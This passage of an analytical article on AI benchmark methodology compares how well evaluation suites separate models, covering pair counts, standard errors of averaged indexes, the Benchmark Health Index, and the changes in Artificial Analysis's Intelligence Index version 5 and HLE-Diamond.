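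The results suggest that unequal preparation causes a considerable part of the differences between models on ordinary tests. They don't show that it always widens the spread, since Zhang and colleagues studied rankings. Scores after equal training measure how good a model could become at a task, but someone who will use a model without further training should care about its current score, whatever produced it. The method also requires training data and models that outsiders can train, which rules out many benchmarks and commercial systems.

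### Checks on what the spread measures

One way to check a spread is to see whether the benchmark ranks models similarly to other tests of the same ability. Qian and colleagues measure this by averaging a benchmark's Kendall's tau with each of the others in its subject area. ARC scores 0.79 and AIME 2024 only 0.52, though AIME's low figure may be partly noise because it has just 30 problems. High agreement can also mislead, since two tests may both reward familiarity with the same question format. And a test of a neglected ability should disagree with existing ones. PRISM-VLM's sycophancy component correlates at most 0.26 with any other component, which Park and Kim regard as a strength.

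Another check uses the order within model families, where larger models should usually do better. Qian and colleagues count how often a larger model fails an item that a smaller relative solves, and calculate

alignment = exp(−12 × share of such reversals).

ARC has an alignment of 0.87, which corresponds to reversals in about 1% of comparisons. SIQA has 0.23, or about 12%.

They conclude that high discriminability and high alignment rarely occur together, but their full results give little support for a trade-off between the two. Only three of the fifteen benchmarks exceed their 0.4 threshold for good discriminability, and all three also exceed their 0.6 threshold for good alignment. Across all fifteen, the correlation between the two measures is slightly positive, at about 0.2. ARC and MMLU-Pro do fit a trade-off. ARC has high alignment but a Discriminability Score of only 0.11, while MMLU-Pro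 has a score of 0.40 and an alignment of 0.36.

Alignment also depends on difficulty. An item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't produce a reversal, so adding such items improves the alignment figure without helping to separate the models. If two models score 95% and 90% and their errors are independent, they will have reversals on 4.5% of items. If they score 55% and 50%, the gap is still 5 points, but they will have reversals on 22.5% of items.

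Hu and colleagues build the expected effect of size into the measure of spread itself:

discriminability = standard deviation of scores × correlation between score and log(model size).

Among six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro has the highest value, 13.1, and GPQA the lowest, 7.0. The correlation between score and model size has little influence on these results. Recalculated from the published scores, it is between about 0.84 and 0.98 on all six benchmarks, and ranking them by standard deviation alone would only swap MMLU and GSM8K. The Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and over such a wide range, larger models will score higher on almost any test. Contamination can also raise the correlation, because larger models tend to memorize more. There is less reason to expect size to help with qualities such as resistance to pressure.

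The most direct check is whether the gaps predict results outside the test, such as success at real tasks or people's preferences. Park and Kim say they have not yet shown this for PRISM-VLM. Outside measures have faults too, since people may prefer a well-written wrong answer, and success at a task can depend on the software around the model. A broad pool of models also makes the gaps look more predictive than they are, just as it makes benchmarks seem to agree more than they do.

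A more demanding test is whether, among models of similar strength, the new score predicts outcomes better than a simpler one. For PRISM-VLM, the simpler score could be plain accuracy or the arithmetic mean of the seven components. If the harmonic mean predicts no better than the arithmetic mean, the 20 points it adds to the range do not help anyone choose a model.

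## Comparing two evaluation suites

A fair comparison applies the same measures and checks to both suites, in an order that leaves little room to pick a winner afterwards:

1. State the decision that the comparison will inform, and choose the measure of spread and the values of *k* to match.
2. Fix a pool of models that have scores on both suites from the same versions and settings.
3. Put the scores on comparable scales, if that is possible.
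4. Report the range and the top-*k* spread on each suite, with a confidence interval for each.
5. Count the pairs of models that each suite separates, using the same test for both, first with all the items and then with equal numbers of items.
6. Report each suite's headroom and what it costs to run one model.

After that, it is still worth checking what produces the spread on whichever suite looks better.

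The third step takes some care. A four-option test starts at about 25%, faulty answer keys can put the maximum below 100%, and on some tests a lower score is better. Once all the scores run in the same direction, the adjustment is

rescaled score = (score − guessing score) / (highest attainable score − guessing score).

If suite B consisted of four-option questions, M7's 25% would be no better than guessing. B's 37-point range would cover 49% of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score, and its 24-point top-five spread would cover 32%. The guessing score and the maximum have to come from the test itself, not from the worst and best scores in the pool. Rescaling multiplies the gaps and their standard errors by the same factor, so it doesn't change which pairs a test separates.

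One can compare the suites at equal size by drawing many random subsets of the larger suite and averaging the counts. But an item may be a single question in one suite and several hours of an agent's work in another, so comparing suites at equal spending is often fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of items.

### A summary for suites A and B

The table below applies these steps to the worked example, with an invented price of $0.10 per item on suite A and $0.50 on suite B. The confidence intervals and pair counts treat the models' scores as independent. The counts for 200 items assume the scores would stay the same.

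| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Range (points) | 57 ± 3.2 | 37 ± 4.0 |
| Top-three spread (points) | 1 ± 1.6 | 13 ± 4.3 |
| Top-five spread (points) | 3 ± 1.8 | 24 ± 4.3 |
| Pairs separated, 1,000 items | 15 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Among the top five | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pairs separated, 200 items | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Among the top five | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Headroom above the best model (points) | 3 | 38 |
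| Cost per model | $100 | $500 |

Suite B separates more pairs at either size, but it costs five times as much. For $100 per model, a developer could run all of A or 200 items of B, and either would separate 15 pairs. Of the 11 pairs that include M6 or M7, A would separate all 11 and B would separate nine. Among the top five models, A would separate four pairs and B would separate six.

To have an 80% chance of telling M5 from M6 and an 80% chance of telling M6 from M7, a developer would need about 40 items from suite A, which would cost a total of $4 per model. The same comparisons would take about 1,250 items like those in suite B, which is more than B contains. Suite A is therefore much better for broadly screening weak and strong models.

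B is better for choosing among the leading models. Telling M1 from M5 takes about 745 items from A but only 64 from B. Telling M1 from M2 would take about 5,300 items like A's or 770 from B, and B would still cost less, at $385 per model compared with $530. A company that needs to screen models and also choose among the leaders could test every candidate on a few dozen items from A and run B only on those that pass.

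### Scores without a common unit

Suites A and B both report the percentage of correct answers, so their ranges are easy to compare. Many suites don't share a unit, and even two percentages can measure different things, in which case a 1-point gap on one scale has no fixed equivalent on the other. Kelly and colleagues show this with twelve models on one set of simple prompts. The models score between 98.5% and 100% on a measure that credits occasional success, and between 18.6% and 92.4% on one that requires consistent success.

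Elo ratings are even less like percentages because they describe the results of head-to-head comparisons. On the standard scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, whether the two are rated 1,100 and 1,000 or 2,100 and 2,000. The scale also has no maximum, so headroom has no clear meaning.

An index that averages Elo ratings with percentages needs a formula to convert between them. In its index, Artificial Analysis gives a 15% weight each to AA-Briefcase, its Elo-rated test of office work, and FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test scored as a percentage. Its formula treats 100 rating points as equal to 5 percentage points on FrontierCode, or 0.75 points on the index. The firm chose this conversion rate and says it may change the formula as models improve, "to maintain meaningful differentiation". Rating gaps can also change without any new tasks or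 answers. When the firm began fitting the ratings with a different statistical model, the ratings moved, although the order of the models stayed largely the same.

Bias scores are harder still to compare. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications and different demographics. In each scenario, the model had to predict who was likely to be selected, such as for a job, and separately decide who should be. Another model judged whether each answer treated the two people equally. The main score is the rate of equal treatment when deciding minus the rate when predicting. It averages +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.14 for GPT-5.5.

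That gap of 0.69 isn't comparable to 69 points of accuracy. The score can be negative, so its range is twice as wide as accuracy's, and it describes a pattern of behaviour rather than a share of right answers. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about the right decision in these scenarios, since some theories of fairness favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal.

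A count of separated pairs has no units, so it can be used for benchmarks scored on different scales. The new score separates 13 of the 15 pairs of models. Accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes, separates 7, and BOLD, a test of bias in generated text, separates none. Bhargava and colleagues caution that the counts also depend on each benchmark's sample size, so these figures don't rank the three benchmarks by quality. Counts from equal numbers of items would be more informative.

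Counting pairs solves the problem of units, but the counts still depend on which sources of noise the test includes. The confidence intervals for the new score come from resampling the scenarios, so they don't account for the wording of the prompts. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing a single word shifted a model's average score by as much as 0.46 and could change the order of the models.

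### Averaged scores

A suite's average score usually has a narrower range than its parts. The range of an average can never exceed the average of the ranges, and it equals that only if the same models are best and worst on every component. For example, in Artificial Analysis's (2026) results for version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks in a command-line environment) and 16 on CritPt (research-level physics). But it has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and it trails Claude Opus 5.5 by only 12 points on the whole index.

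Averaging benchmarks can narrow the range of scores without making models harder to separate, because it also reduces noise. In Park and Kim's results, the average of fifteen older benchmarks has a narrower range than ScienceQA alone but separates more model pairs than any of the fifteen does by itself, largely because it draws on many more items.

The noise in an average depends on the weights as well as the items. If the components' errors are independent,

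standard error of the average = √(Σ *w*ᵢ² × SEᵢ²),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of a component and SEᵢ its standard error. A small benchmark with a large weight can make the average noisier than the best component. The table below applies the formula to eight of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index, for a model that scores 50% on each. It leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating needs a different calculation.

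| Evaluation | Tasks | Weight | Standard error (points) | Share of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% | 0.9 | 1% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 | 1% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 5% | 2.0 | under 1% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 4.4 | 18% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 5.0 | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 6.0 | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 6.2 | 16% |
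| CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | 10% | 7.9 | 27% |

Together these give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.9 for AA-Omniscience alone. Four evaluations, with 308 tasks in total, account for about 95% of the variance. The standard errors are upper limits, because Artificial Analysis runs many of the tasks three or five times, which removes some of the noise in the models' answers. They matter only for claims about other similar tasks, not for which model did best on these.

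With a standard error of 1.5 points, an unpaired test would need a gap of about 4 points to separate two models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, so this test wouldn't separate the first model from either of the next two. It would separate Claude Opus 5.5 from Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 50. A paired test might detect smaller gaps, but it would need the results on individual tasks.

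Giving the small evaluations less weight would reduce the noise but make the index mostly a test of academic knowledge. The current weights may well be right for a firm that wants to measure practical work. Even so, a 1-point lead on such an index is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### The Benchmark Health Index

Some researchers combine discrimination with other qualities in a single score for each benchmark. The most elaborate of these is the Benchmark Health Index, which Zhu and colleagues calculated for the 158 benchmarks in their audit, using results from 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026.

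The discrimination term, one of three in the index, combines the 10th-to-90th percentile band with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. Zhu and colleagues rescale each measure so that the lowest value among the benchmarks becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then average the two with weights based on their standard deviations.

The headroom term is mostly a weighted average of the distance between the models' scores and the maximum:

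headroom = 0.8 × (1 − weighted mean score) + 0.2 × (1 − projected mean score).

Stronger models count for more in the weighted mean. A model's strength is its win rate against other models on every benchmark except the one being assessed, which is left out to avoid circular reasoning. Strength is reduced somewhat if the model has few reported scores. The projection extends the recent trend in scores by 30 days.

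The adoption term is

adoption = √(total strength of the models with a reported score / total strength of all the models),

so a benchmark does well if the developers of strong models report results on it. The final score is

index = 0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × headroom + 0.316 × adoption.

A statistical procedure set these weights by favouring terms that vary a lot across benchmarks and correlate weakly with the other terms. This avoids arbitrary choices by the researchers, but the weights don't reflect anyone's reason for choosing a benchmark. A company selecting a model for its own use, for example, has little reason to give adoption nearly a third of the weight.

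| Benchmark | Models | Share of pairs | Percentile band | Discrimination | Headroom | Adoption | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ZeroBench | 6 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Tau2-bench Telecom | 25 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
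| HumanEval | 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first of the 158 benchmarks, with fairly high values on all three terms. Spread and headroom differ widely in the next two rows. Tau2-bench Telecom has a discrimination score of 0.90 but headroom of only 0.11, because its weighted mean score is already about 89%. Its wide percentile band probably comes from a few weak models scoring far below a large group near the maximum, as on suite A. ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, has a weighted mean of about 14%, which leaves a lot of headroom, but its discrimination score is only 0.52. Across all the benchmarks, the rank correlation between discrimination and headroom is 0.46.

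A single index does not show this difference. ZeroBench has the higher total, 0.56 compared with 0.49, but Tau2-bench Telecom may be more useful to someone screening out weak customer-service agents this month. The ranking also depends on which terms the index includes. Removing the headroom term moves the average benchmark by 16 places, and one benchmark by 82.

HumanEval shows how small pools can distort the discrimination term. With scores reported for only four models, it has a perfect share of separated pairs, and it outranks MMLU-Pro on discrimination although its percentile band is narrower. A perfect share is easy to reach with so few models. If four models' scores were distributed uniformly at random between the best and the worst, all six pairs would pass the 2% threshold about 88% of the time. The 47 models on MMLU-Pro would need almost perfectly even spacing for every pair to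 pass.

The threshold is also too low to filter out noise on HumanEval. The four models' scores span roughly 12 to 18 points, depending on how the percentiles are calculated, so 2% of the range is less than 0.4 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, each worth about 0.6 points, so two models count as separated even if they differ by a single problem.

Because the threshold is a percentage of the range, removing one model can also change whether two others count as different. On suite A, 2% of the range is 1.14 points, and 15 of the 21 pairs (71%) pass. Removing M7 cuts the range to 27 points and the threshold to 0.54. The share of separated pairs rises to 93% because pairs such as M1 and M2 now count as different, although their scores have not changed. Zhu and colleagues found that the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed when they varied the threshold between 0.5% and 5%, but every threshold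 they tried was a percentage of the range.

Benchmarks with no maximum score need another convention. Zhu and colleagues divide each score by 1.25 times the best observed score, which always puts the best model at 80 out of 100. This works badly for Elo ratings. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,200 become 80 and 64, a gap of 16 points. Adding 500 to both wouldn't change the predicted results of comparisons between the models, but it would shrink the rescaled gap to 12 points.

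To check the whole index, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that researchers widely regard as saturated with five that remain in active use. The saturated ones average 0.225 and the active ones 0.605. The clear gap is unsurprising because ceiling effects were one of the reasons for labelling a benchmark as saturated, and the index measures headroom directly. The index is a reasonable first filter for a long list of benchmarks. For choosing between two suites, its separate terms and the number of models are more useful than its total.

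### The Intelligence Index, version 5

Suite operators have to make these comparisons whenever they replace a benchmark. In January 2026, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the coding test LiveCodeBench, VentureBeat reported. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced two tests of AI agents with harder ones that it said would "better separate frontier models". In September, it said its changes were also meant to make the tasks more realistic and to stop developers from gaming the index. It doubled the weight of private test material to 40%.

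Version 5 followed on 27 October and raised that weight to 60%. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, introduced new versions of three other evaluations, and removed three others. It noted that all nine evaluations leave significant room for progress. The best scores on the eight that report percentages or similar points range from 33% to 78%.

The firm published three before-and-after gaps, in index points:

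| Gap | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and best open-weight model | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum and low effort | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum and low effort | 10 | 20 |

The 12-point gap is much larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which are all new or revised, contribute about 8.5 of the 12 points. The gap also depends on which models are compared. The best open-weight model in the comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best model whose weights were already publicly available scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

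Part of the wider spread comes from how the questions were selected. The CritPt component uses 40 of the benchmark's 70 questions because Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two models always solve those 30, removing those questions multiplies the gap between their scores by 70/40, or 1.75. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 11 points on the remaining questions, which would be about 6 points on the full set if both always solve the removed ones. With only one attempt per question, an unpaired test on 40 questions would need a gap of about 20 points to distinguish the two models.

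The other two rows of the table compare a model with itself at different effort settings. Extra reasoning raises scores more on version 5 than on version 4.3, perhaps because more of the tasks require long sequences of work. Mixing effort settings in a pool of models therefore inflates the spread more on version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between low and maximum effort, while its cost rises from $0.98 to $10.04 per task. A buyer might reasonably care more about cost than about the gaps between the top models, since GPT-6.1 Sol scores within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

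When the firm revised AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, it removed saturated and public questions, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6 points. A few models must therefore have fallen much further than the rest, so the spread may have changed even though the typical score hardly did.

### HLE-Diamond

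The same update replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, its refined 1,000-question version. Scale Labs gave the noise ceiling as the reason for HLE-Rolling, and that ceiling was probably a concern here too.

Known errors justified refining the questions. Zhai and colleagues found errors across the test, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions in which 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The reviewed questions had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the test. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted an item response model to the results of 29 AI models on the multiple-choice questions without images. They concluded that this part of the test might have limited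 ability to separate the strongest models.

It is still unclear whether HLE-Diamond separates the leading models better than the original test. On the new version, the top three are Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%, GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%, a spread of 8 points. The top three entries on the firm's August leaderboard for the original test were much closer together, but two of them were the same model, and the leading models have changed since. A proper comparison would need scores on both versions for the same models at the same settings.

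The new version has fewer questions, so its scores are less precise. On the original 2,500 questions, the best model's score has a 95% margin of error of 1.9 points. With 1,000 questions, a score of 68% has a margin of 2.9 points, so the gaps between models have to be about one and a half times as wide to be equally convincing. Removing faulty questions may widen the gaps by that much, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

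The split between reasoning and knowledge helps explain the gap at the top. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%. The knowledge half separates these two models more clearly than the whole test does. Their 8-point difference on knowledge is above the limit of about 6 points that an unpaired comparison can detect with 500 questions, while their 4-point difference on the whole test is right at the limit for its size.
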